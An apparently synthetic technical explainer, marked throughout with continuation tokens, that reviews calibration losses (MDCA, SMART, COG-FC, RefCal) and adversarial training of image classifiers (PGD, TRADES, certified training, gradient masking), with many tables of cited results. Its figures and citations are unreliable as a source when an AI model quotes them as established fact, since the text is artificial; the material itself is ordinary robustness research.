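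The study reports five runs per result, but Guo, Tao and colleagues downloaded the CIFAR networks already trained, so the runs appear to repeat only the recalibration. The gap of 0.03 in NLL between MMCE and cross-entropy after SMART could therefore easily come from chance in training. The advantage of focal loss is better supported because it appears on all four CIFAR-100 architectures.

The same paper tests MDCA on ImageNet and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same 1,000 classes. The table gives the paper's ECE results, in percent, for MDCA and temperature scaling.

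| Test images | Network | Untreated | MDCA | Temperature scaling | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 3.65 | 3.58 | 2.17 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 5.62 | 10.79 | 3.60 | 0.48 |
| Sketches | ResNet-50 | 22.32 | 1.06 | 2.06 | 0.92 |
| Sketches | Vision transformer | 16.57 | 9.25 | 5.75 | 0.98 |

Temperature scaling beats MDCA in three of the four cases. MDCA barely reduces the ResNet's error on ordinary images and nearly doubles the transformer's error, but it removes 95% of the ResNet's error on sketches. The post-hoc methods probably had an advantage on the sketches, however, because the researchers seem to have fitted the temperature on labelled sketches, which a user facing an unexpected change of input wouldn't have. A temperature fitted on photographs would be unlikely to bring the ResNet's error down from 22% to 2%.

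A second comparison, by a team that includes the MDCA paper's first author, appears in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026). It used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and averaged three runs. Cross-entropy gave an ECE of 5.95%, focal loss with MDCA gave 5.71%, and MMCE gave 8.67%. Accuracy ranged only from 72.7% with MMCE to 73.9% with cross-entropy.

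MDCA helped more on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the rarest class has a tenth as many training images as the most common one. Focal loss with MDCA had an ECE of 11.3%, against 21.7% for cross-entropy, but its accuracy was 1.4 points lower. MMCE again did worse than cross-entropy, with an ECE of 25.9%. MDCA was combined with focal loss here, so some or all of the gain may come from focal loss.

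These results can't show whether MDCA beats temperature scaling, because the temperature-scaled baseline looks faulty. On the unbalanced data, the network's accuracy is 47.6% before scaling and 45.4% after, but temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. ECE is also higher after scaling on both datasets. The results before and after scaling may come from separately trained networks, or the temperature may have been badly fitted.

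Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, found that post-hoc methods also gave better calibration than regularisers in regression, where a network predicts a distribution over a number instead of a class. The regularisers offered a favourable trade-off between calibration and sharpness, so a user who wants predictions that are both narrow and well calibrated might still prefer them.

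### Fitting a calibration loss after training

A calibration loss can also fit a small post-hoc calibrator, as Karandikar and colleagues did with a temperature.

*h-calibration* argues that binned ECE is unsuitable even for fitting a calibrator. Many different sets of confidences have the same bin averages, so a calibrator could reach zero error under one choice of bins and have a large error under another. The paper calls this overfitting to the bins.

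This matters more when the calibrator is more flexible. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it can hardly exploit the bins. SMART has 49 parameters, in a small network with 16 hidden units that computes a temperature from the margin, the difference between the two highest logits. The margin is large when one class scores well above the others. Predictions with the same margin get the same temperature.

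Guo, Tao and colleagues fitted both calibrators with several losses on a fifth of the ImageNet validation images and tested them on the rest. Their preferred loss is soft-binned ECE with the absolute value |x| replaced by √(x² + δ²), which removes the corner at zero. The table gives the test ECE in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Calibrator | Fitted to NLL | Fitted to Brier score | Fitted to soft-binned ECE | Fitted to smoothed version |
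|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Temperature scaling | 2.04 | 2.31 | 3.16 | 2.12 |
| ResNet-50 | SMART | 0.93 | 1.38 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Vision transformer | Temperature scaling | 3.73 | 3.11 | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| Vision transformer | SMART | 3.62 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

With a single temperature, the calibration loss helps little on the transformer and not at all on the ResNet. With SMART on the transformer, switching from NLL to the smoothed calibration loss cuts ECE from 3.62% to 0.48%. Changing the input has a smaller effect. With the same loss, replacing the margin with entropy, confidence or other summaries of the logits gives an ECE between 0.75% and 1.20% on the transformer.

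However, fitting SMART to the Brier score also lowers the transformer's ECE to 0.80%, which is lower than the ECE from fitting it to ordinary soft-binned ECE. Differences this small are hard to interpret because, at 80% accuracy, the noise floor for 40,000 test images and 15 evenly filled bins is about 0.6%.

NLL did so badly here because the calibrator had to use the same temperature for predictions with similar margins. Suppose many predictions in such a group are underconfident and a few are overconfident. Lowering their shared temperature improves the underconfident predictions but moves the overconfident ones further from their true accuracy, and NLL can still fall overall. Guo, Tao and colleagues prove that this can happen and give an example. When they fitted SMART to NLL on another vision transformer, NLL fell by a further 15% between the 30th and 80th passes through the data, while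 ECE rose by 8% of its value.

NLL is a proper scoring rule, so its conflict with calibration error comes from the calibrator's limits. A user has to decide which of the two to favour.

The theoretical case for the smoothed loss is weaker than the experimental one. Guo, Tao and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the loss is an upper bound on a smooth measure of calibration error, apart from a term that depends only on bin width. But this version compares each confidence with a single outcome, 0 or 1. It therefore rewards full confidence, as SECE does with a very narrow kernel, so lowering the bound can make calibration worse.

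The loss they actually use compares averages within soft bins, which avoids this problem. Extending the proof to this loss requires an extra term for how much correctness minus confidence varies within a bin. For a network that always reports a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, that term is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is too large for the guarantee to be informative.

Lowering ECE also doesn't always lower NLL. On CIFAR-100, Guo, Tao and colleagues applied SMART to 12 networks trained with the Brier score or one of two focal losses. ECE fell on all 12, but NLL rose slightly on eight. These networks needed little correction, so fitting to calibration error lowered ECE but made the probabilities slightly worse overall. SMART lowered both ECE and NLL for networks trained with cross-entropy, which were badly overconfident.

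### Changing the training without a calibration loss

Two recent methods try to produce calibrated networks by changing how the layers learn. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) describe training as a game between the network and its calibrator. The calibrator moves first, and its update accounts for how the network will respond. In COG-FC, the recommended version, the calibrator is the network's own final layer. The final layer and the other layers are trained with cross-entropy on the same batches, so in practice the method is ordinary training with a lower learning rate for the final layer. On CIFAR-100, the rate was 0.00001 for that layer and 0.001 for the rest.

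They trained a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds. The ECE values in the table use 10 bins.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65.0% | 26.6% | 2.98 | 0.60 |
| Cross-entropy + temperature scaling | 65.0% | 18.9% | 1.78 | 0.53 |
| Label smoothing | 65.8% | 4.1% | 1.58 | 0.48 |
| V-TST | 52.7% | 2.3% | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| COG-FC | 70.5% | 8.0% | 1.08 | 0.41 |

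V-TST trains a network normally, freezes its early layers and retrains the last ones with a Bayesian method. It has the lowest ECE in the table but also the lowest accuracy and the worst Brier score, so someone choosing by ECE would pick a poor network. COG-FC has the third-lowest ECE but is clearly best on accuracy, NLL and the Brier score.

The slower final layer may not be the reason for COG's better calibration. Kalampalikis and colleagues tuned the learning rates for COG and divided them by 10 every 10 passes through the data, but gave the cross-entropy network a fixed rate of 0.0001. After 40 of the 300 passes, COG's learning rates are 10,000 times smaller than at the start, and the network has almost stopped changing. Overconfidence grows mainly late in training, so this schedule could reduce it much as early stopping does. Their full comparison doesn't include a network with the same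 schedule and the same learning rate in every layer, which would show what the slower layer adds. The cross-entropy network had some protection against late overconfidence, because they kept the version of each network with the best Brier score on held-out images.

A slow final layer could still help by itself. Adam, the training algorithm used, changes a parameter by roughly its learning rate or less at each step. With about 186 steps per pass, a weight in the final layer can move by only about 0.02 over all of training. That limits how far the layer can inflate the logits, though earlier layers can still inflate them by producing larger outputs.

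The comparison with post-hoc methods is also less clear than it looks in the table, because the fitting procedure for temperature scaling may not have found the best temperature. An ECE of 18.9% is very high after temperature scaling. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, temperature scaling raised the average NLL from 0.23 to 0.24. A well-fitted temperature should rarely make NLL worse, since a temperature of 1 leaves the network unchanged.

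COG-FC had no advantage over post-hoc calibration where the post-hoc method worked properly. Matrix scaling, which fits a matrix and an offset to the logits, matched COG-FC's NLL of 0.16 on the SVHN house numbers. On CIFAR-10, it reached an NLL of 0.28, against 0.38 for both COG-FC and temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, the larger matrix failed to converge and the NLL was 19.1. A method without a separate calibrator avoids that risk, and it saves effort on CelebA, where ordinary post-hoc calibration needs 40 calibrators. COG-FC also had the best results on CelebA, though the differences were small.

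In RefCal, Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues first train the network to represent images of the same class similarly and images of different classes differently. They do this to improve refinement, their term for how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions. They then freeze the representations and train a classifier on top with one of the usual calibration methods. The table gives their results on the unbalanced version of CIFAR-100.

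| Method | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: ECE | RefCal: accuracy | RefCal: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.6% | 21.7% | 58.5% | 13.8% |
| MMCE | 49.1% | 25.9% | 55.9% | 7.9% |
| Focal loss + MDCA | 46.2% | 11.3% | 58.7% | 10.8% |
| Label smoothing | 47.8% | 9.2% | 58.9% | 8.8% |
| MixUp | 52.9% | 6.1% | 56.4% | 18.8% |

The main gain is in accuracy, which explains the lower ECE in the cross-entropy row. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Under that assumption, average confidence was 69% with ordinary training and 72% with RefCal, so ECE fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

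With MMCE, the same sum gives 75% and 64%, so the confidence did fall. This is the best result for MMCE in these comparisons, but accuracy is 2.6 points lower than for RefCal with cross-entropy. That result doesn't hold on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-100, where RefCal has an ECE of 8.4% with MMCE and 5.2% with cross-entropy. MixUp becomes much worse under RefCal on both datasets. In these experiments, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues compare accuracy, refinement and several versions of calibration error, but not NLL or the Brier score.

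Ray and Srivastava's VOLTA also relies on simpler training. They found that their network did not need auxiliary margin, reconstruction, diversity or contrastive losses. None of these losses measured calibration, so the result is not evidence against calibration losses.

### When a calibration loss is worth its cost

On ImageNet, Guo, Tao and colleagues needed 2.4 seconds to fit a temperature and 23 seconds to fit SMART. Training with a calibration loss requires a new network for every penalty weight λ tried. If a few thousand labelled examples can be spared, it makes sense to train the classifier with cross-entropy, focal loss or the Brier score and then recalibrate it. If one temperature leaves too much error, the next option is a calibrator with a few dozen parameters, which is also where a calibration loss takes the least compute to use.

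The case for training on calibration error is stronger in segmentation. Temperature scaling divides every voxel's logits by the same number, but errors concentrate at the edges of organs and tumours, where a network can be overconfident even if its background predictions are well calibrated. Calibration error is also less noisy as a loss on scans than on batches of photographs.

A change in the inputs after deployment is a weaker reason to train on calibration error. Temperature scaling needs labelled examples of the new inputs to work reliably, and these may not exist. A calibration loss doesn't need them, but without them the network learns nothing about the new inputs. In Kalampalikis and colleagues' tests on corrupted CIFAR images and rotated house numbers, label smoothing had a lower NLL than both temperature scaling and COG-FC on all three datasets, but the tests didn't include a calibration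 loss. MDCA's results on sketches range from excellent for one network to poor for another, so users would have to test it on their own network.

The most direct test is to train one network with the calibration loss and one without, then fit a temperature to each on the same held-out data. If the two networks then have equal NLL and Brier scores, the calibration loss has no benefit over temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter.

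## How is attack success turned into a training target?

An attack success rate is based on a count, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. It also depends on the worst input within the perturbation budget, and finding that input is itself an optimisation problem. Adversarial training replaces the count with a smooth loss and attacks every training batch to find inputs where that loss is high.

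### The min-max objective

Let L(θ, x, y) be the cross-entropy of a network with parameters θ on an input x whose correct class is y. The objective is

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [max over |δ_i| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The term in brackets is the loss under the worst perturbation δ within the budget ε, and its average is the adversarial risk. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this formula to treat attacks and defences as parts of one problem, in which the attack solves the inner maximisation and training solves the outer minimisation.

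If L were 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average would be the adversarial classification error, which is 1 minus the true robust accuracy. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) points out that minimising this kind of error is intractable even without an attacker. The attack also needs a smooth loss. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives the two usual choices as cross-entropy and the margin loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class.

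### One step of PGD training

A common recipe for CIFAR-10, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also follow, has a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255. Each batch goes through the following procedure:

1. Add random noise of at most 8/255 to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
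3. Move any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten attack steps.
5. Compute the loss on the attacked images and update the network's parameters once to lower it.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇_x L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

where α is the step size. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and the random start moves it to 103. If its gradient stays positive, the next values are 105, 107 and 108, where the budget stops it. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so a pixel with a small gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient.

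The parameter update treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the network also changes the worst perturbation. This gives the right gradient if the attack has found the true maximum, because slightly adjusting the perturbation can then barely increase the loss. The attack has to be rerun for the next batch because perturbations computed for the old parameters may no longer work.

Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the maximum loss by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This doesn't rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find significantly higher losses, and the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network has been only slightly lower in later testing.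 They reported 46% under their strongest attack, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

### The cost of attacking every batch

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch, and ten attack steps add ten more of each. The attack's backward passes take less compute because they don't need gradients for the parameters. Suppose a forward pass, passing gradients back through the layers, and computing the parameter gradients each take one unit of compute. An ordinary step then takes 3 units and a PGD training step takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23, or about 7.7 times as much.

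Bartoldson and colleagues put the ratio at 9. They use the TRADES loss, which also processes the original images. A rough count of 27 units for this loss gives the same ratio.

ImageNet training often uses three attack steps, which by the same count takes three times the computation of ordinary training. *Generalist++* (2025) uses only three steps to save computation, and the four main networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were also trained with three steps. Both papers use a budget of 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

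### The exact solution for a linear classifier

The inner maximisation has an exact solution for a linear classifier with two classes. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be w·x + b, whose sign gives the predicted class. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right, and the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is ln(1 + exp(−m)).

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y × Σ w_i δ_i. Each term is lowest when δ_i = −ε × y × sign(w_i), and it then equals −ε|w_i|. Adding the terms gives −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so

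worst-case loss = ln(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

A single FGSM step of size ε finds this perturbation. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the weights average 0.05 in absolute value, ‖w‖₁ is 154 and a step of ε = 8/255 lowers every margin by 4.8. For an image with a margin of 4, the loss rises from 0.02 to 1.18 and the probability of the correct class falls from 98% to 31%. Each value changes by at most about 3% of the brightness scale, but the effects add up over all 3,072 values.

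Training on attacked inputs is therefore the same as training on the originals with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin, which makes the attack a regulariser. Because the subtraction happens inside the logistic function, its effect fades for inputs that keep a large margin under attack, whereas an ordinary penalty λ‖w‖₁ added to the loss keeps pushing the weights down.

Shrinking the weights alone doesn't make the classifier robust either. Halving all the weights and b halves both m and ε‖w‖₁, so every vulnerable input stays vulnerable. An input is robust only if m/‖w‖₁ is greater than ε, so training has to increase that ratio by shifting weight towards pixels that contribute more to the margin.

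With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own worst perturbation. Gowal and colleagues prove that targeting each wrong class in turn always finds an optimal perturbation for a linear model. Ordinary PGD can move towards a class it cannot reach. In their simulation with random three-class linear classifiers and two starts per input, PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the vulnerable inputs. Even for a linear model, then, a failed PGD attack doesn't prove that an input is robust.

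### Penalising the input gradient

The loss of a deep network is nearly linear over a small enough region:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇_x L(x)

The argument for the linear classifier then gives an approximate worst-case loss of

L(x) + ε‖∇_x L(x)‖₁

To first order, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the input gradient. Training on this penalty takes two backward passes instead of an iterative attack. The first computes the input gradient, and the second computes how the parameters affect it.

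The approximation can fail badly even for a linear classifier, because the logistic loss is curved. If an input has a margin of 7 and an attack lowers the margin by 10, the clean loss is 0.0009 and the first-order estimate of the attacked loss is 0.01, but the true attacked loss is 3.05. A confident, correct prediction has a tiny loss gradient, so the penalty is close to zero. FGSM training avoids this error because it uses the linear approximation only to choose the perturbation, then computes the true loss at the perturbed input.

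In a deep network, the logits are also nonlinear in the input. The gradient at a training image doesn't determine the loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget, so a network can lower a penalty on that gradient by making its loss flat at the image and steep nearby, which is one form of gradient masking. RobustBench includes a network whose training made its input gradients resemble natural images, and the network's robust accuracy is 0.26%.

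Training with one attack step has a similar weakness, which gets worse as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM, a single-step method with a noisy start, with multi-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy is 22.68% for N-FGSM and 23.78% for PGD. At 32/255, it falls to 0% for N-FGSM and 4.13% for PGD. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist the single-step attack but not stronger ones.

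Some methods therefore penalise curvature as well. Local linearisation penalises the largest value of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇_x L(x)| over perturbations δ within the attack budget, so that the gradient can be used to estimate the loss on attacked inputs more accurately. Finding this maximum again requires an inner search, but a short one can be enough.

### TRADES

PGD training uses only attacked images, so the user can't directly choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates the two aims. It starts from a division of the adversarial classification error that follows from the conversion between attack success and robust accuracy:

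1 − robust accuracy = (1 − clean accuracy) + clean accuracy × attack success rate

In the first section's example, the 46% error under attack splits into 10% that was wrong beforehand and 36% that the attack flipped. TRADES has a loss term for each part:

loss = cross-entropy(p(x), y) + β × max over δ of KL(p(x), p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k/q_k), is zero when two lists are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose an attack changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. If the first class is correct, the clean cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is 0.105 + 5 × 0.226 = 1.24, most of it from the divergence term. Raising β favours stability under attack over clean accuracy.

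The stability term doesn't use the label, so TRADES can compute it on unlabelled images. But a network that ignores its input gets a perfect score on this term, much as mean replacement gets a near-perfect calibration error, so the cross-entropy term has to keep the predictions informative. The stability term also penalises changes to a wrong prediction, even when the change would correct it.

### Certified training

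The loss that an attack reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training can reduce it while the worst-case loss stays high. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, which limits the worst-case loss.

Interval bound propagation is a simple way to get an upper bound. It starts with the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε for each pixel and computes an interval for each unit, layer by layer. If each input i to a unit can change by up to r_i, the unit's weighted sum can change by at most Σ |w_i| r_i. For a single linear layer, every r_i is ε, so this bound equals the exact ε‖w‖₁ from before.

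At the last layer, the method takes the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logits for the others. Suppose the correct logit lies between 1 and 3 and the only other logit lies between 0 and 2. In the worst case, the correct logit is 1 and the other is 2, which gives a cross-entropy of 1.31. Training lowers this worst-case value.

With several layers, the bound can be far too loose. For example, if two units both equal x and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always zero, but interval propagation treats the units as independent and allows anything from −2ε to 2ε. Training then penalises the network for changes that can't occur, which restricts what it can learn.

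The certified network on RobustBench, a five-layer model from 2020, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, about 40 points below that of the TRADES network on the same leaderboard. Some of that difference comes from the certified network's smaller size.

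### Does a lower loss mean fewer errors under attack?

Researchers call a smooth loss consistent if minimizing its average also minimizes the classification error. An adversarially consistent loss does the same when both quantities are worst cases within the budget. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a 2022 result by Meunier and colleagues that a family of losses used in practice is not adversarially consistent.

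An example with the logistic loss shows what can go wrong. Suppose the attacker can turn any input into any other within the budget, and every input is equally likely to belong to either class. One classifier gives every input a score of 0.01, so it is wrong half the time with or without an attack. Another gives some inputs 0.01 and others −0.01, so the attacker can always cause an error.

| Scores | Worst-case loss | Error under attack |
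|---|---|---|
| 0.01 everywhere | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.01 on some inputs, −0.01 on others | 0.698 | 100% |

As the scores shrink towards zero, both losses approach 0.693, the lowest possible value, but the errors stay at 50% and 100%. Without an attacker, both classifiers would have an error of 50%. The labels in this example are coin flips, so it doesn't show that training fails on photographs with clear labels.

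An adversarial risk near zero guarantees that almost no attack can succeed. An attack that causes an error must lower the probability of the correct class to one half or less, which makes the cross-entropy at least ln 2, or 0.69. The adversarial classification error is therefore at most the adversarial risk divided by 0.69. Current networks are far from zero risk. A network with an error of 26% under attack must have an adversarial risk of at least 0.18. The guarantee also requires the true adversarial risk, which an attack can only bound from below.

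Frank and Niles-Weed prove that some attacks are the strongest possible against every function that minimises the worst-case loss. They suggest this might explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Their theorems also support algorithms that improve the network and the perturbations together, instead of restarting the attack for every update.

### Accuracy gained and lost

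The table gives RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under AutoAttack. The TRADES network used a marginally smaller budget in training.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Curvature penalty | ResNet-18 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| PGD, by Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Local linearisation | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
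| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD with early stopping | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| TRADES with 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Ordinary training gives no robustness at this budget. The network in the last row, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), still led the leaderboard in April 2026. A modified version of that network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second, because another attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

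Habibi, Ziu and colleagues report a higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without any adversarial training. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), they combine a network of coupled oscillators with self-supervised pretraining. Their network starts from random internal states, so they used a version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers. They caution that the result isn't directly comparable with the RobustBench scores.

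Papers on robustness rarely report how accurate their networks would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 184 robust networks.

| Data and budget | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
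| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

About half the comparisons use a related architecture because the exact one had no published score. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 13.96 points and the CIFAR-10 loss at 8/255 rises slightly to 7.92. All the ImageNet matches are exact. Many of the robust networks were also trained on extra data, which may hide some of the loss.

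The best ImageNet networks do much better than the average. One large Swin transformer has a clean accuracy of 78.9% and a robust accuracy of 59.6% at 4/255.

These figures depend heavily on the budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement*, PGD training of a small network on CIFAR-10 gives robust accuracies of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A network could score 10% by always predicting the same class, so the training has almost no benefit at the largest budget.

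### Robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed this in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. By contrast, ordinary image classifiers, like the CIFAR-100 network of Guo and colleagues, often keep getting more accurate on test images until late in training.

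Stopping at the peak avoids most of the damage, as long as the researcher finds the peak on a validation set rather than the test set. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping let plain PGD training match the gains of nearly all the newer methods they considered. In the table, TRADES beats the original PGD network by 9 percentage points, but PGD with early stopping and a larger network does slightly better than TRADES. An improvement attributed to a new loss can therefore come from when training stopped.

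More data also helps, because the network is less able to memorise individual attacked images. PreActResNet-18, which scored 46.95% in the budget comparison, reaches 56.66% on RobustBench with a million synthetic images and 58.50% with 100 million. The training recipes differ in other ways too, so data may not account for the whole gain.

### Scaling

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more data and computation can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted the attacked loss with

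loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. They also let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With good images, the best use of extra computation is to increase N and D at roughly the same rate.

The fit showed that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they had. With the same computation that produced the previous record of 70.69%, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59%. The new record of 73.71% took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations on 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

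Architecture also affects the result. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the curvature of the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer. Robust accuracy peaked at moderate curvature under TRADES and two other training methods, though they ran each setting only once.

The scaling fit predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. That is a billion times the computation used for their best network, so the prediction is a long extrapolation.

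Some of the remaining error may come from the target. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network got right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, they classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or replaced it with what looked like another class. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

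The study is small, and the judges were not independent. But if a change of 8/255 really makes a horse look like another animal, a network that still labels the image "horse" gets credit for an answer most people would reject. Preliminary results from the same team suggest that attacks during training also create such images, so the training loss would also reward a label that no longer fits.

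## When does a low attack success rate overstate robustness?

A low attack success rate overstates robustness whenever a network has adversarial inputs that the attack can't find. Although a successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because a different attack might have succeeded within the same budget. Training a network against an attack can make that attack fail while leaving adversarial inputs that it can't find.

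### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues gave this gap a name and a formula. Let L(θ) be the true adversarial risk of a network with parameters θ, and let L̂(θ, f) be its average loss on the inputs that an attack f produces. Then

obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

Obscurity, the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss an attack finds, is never negative, because no attack can find an input worse than the worst one. Ordinary test loss isn't biased in this way, because its errors average out over random test sets. Adding test images doesn't reduce obscurity, because the attack has the same weaknesses on all of them.

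The formula also gives L̂ = L − obscurity, so training can lower the measured loss L̂ by reducing the true risk L or by increasing obscurity, and L̂ alone isn't enough to tell which happened. The same problem arises when choosing between trained networks. Suppose one network has a true error of 50% under the worst perturbations and the attack finds 47%, while another has a true error of 60% and the attack finds 30%. A researcher who relies on the attack results will pick the second network, even though it is less robust.

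Nobody can compute obscurity exactly, but Uesato and colleagues argue that it is easier to reason about than robustness. To judge it, an evaluator asks whether the attack would find adversarial inputs if the network had any. For several published defences, Uesato and colleagues expected that the attack would not find them.

### Gradient masking

Gradient-based attacks choose each step from the slope of the loss at the current input. This works only if that slope predicts the loss at nearby inputs. Gradient masking makes the slope a poor predictor without removing the adversarial inputs, so these attacks can miss them.

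Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise a pixel from 100 to 108, which changes its rounded value from 96 to 112. That change is twice the budget, so the defence makes some pixels easier to manipulate even though it defeats PGD.

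Uesato and colleagues got around masked gradients with an attack called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It picks a random sign v_i, +1 or −1, for each pixel i, shifts the whole image by a small amount h in that pattern and then in the opposite one, and compares the losses:

slope for pixel i ≈ [L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / (2h × v_i)

Averaging over many random patterns cancels most of the effect of the other pixels. Because SPSA compares points a finite distance apart, it can detect changes that the gradient misses. But it is orders of magnitude less efficient than a gradient attack, so it has little use inside a training loop.

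The table gives results for each defence, first in a reproduction of the kind of evaluation it originally received and then under a stronger attack. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Data | Robust accuracy, original kind of attack | Robust accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | About 1% |
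| Denoising network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | Under 10% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | No comparable drop |

PixelDefend changes each image to make it more likely under a generative model, then classifies the result. Gradients vanish during backpropagation through this long procedure, so the original tests relied partly on adversarial images made for the undefended classifier. SPSA attacked the whole system directly. The original evaluation found a classification error of 25%, but the true error is at least 90%, so the obscurity (the gap between the two) is at least 65 percentage points.

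A denoising network won a competition against attackers who didn't know the defence. Its gradients were usable, but the original evaluation used adversarial images made for the classifier alone. Ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero. A low attack success rate can therefore overstate robustness when the attack targets the wrong system, even if nothing masks the gradients.

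### Catastrophic overfitting

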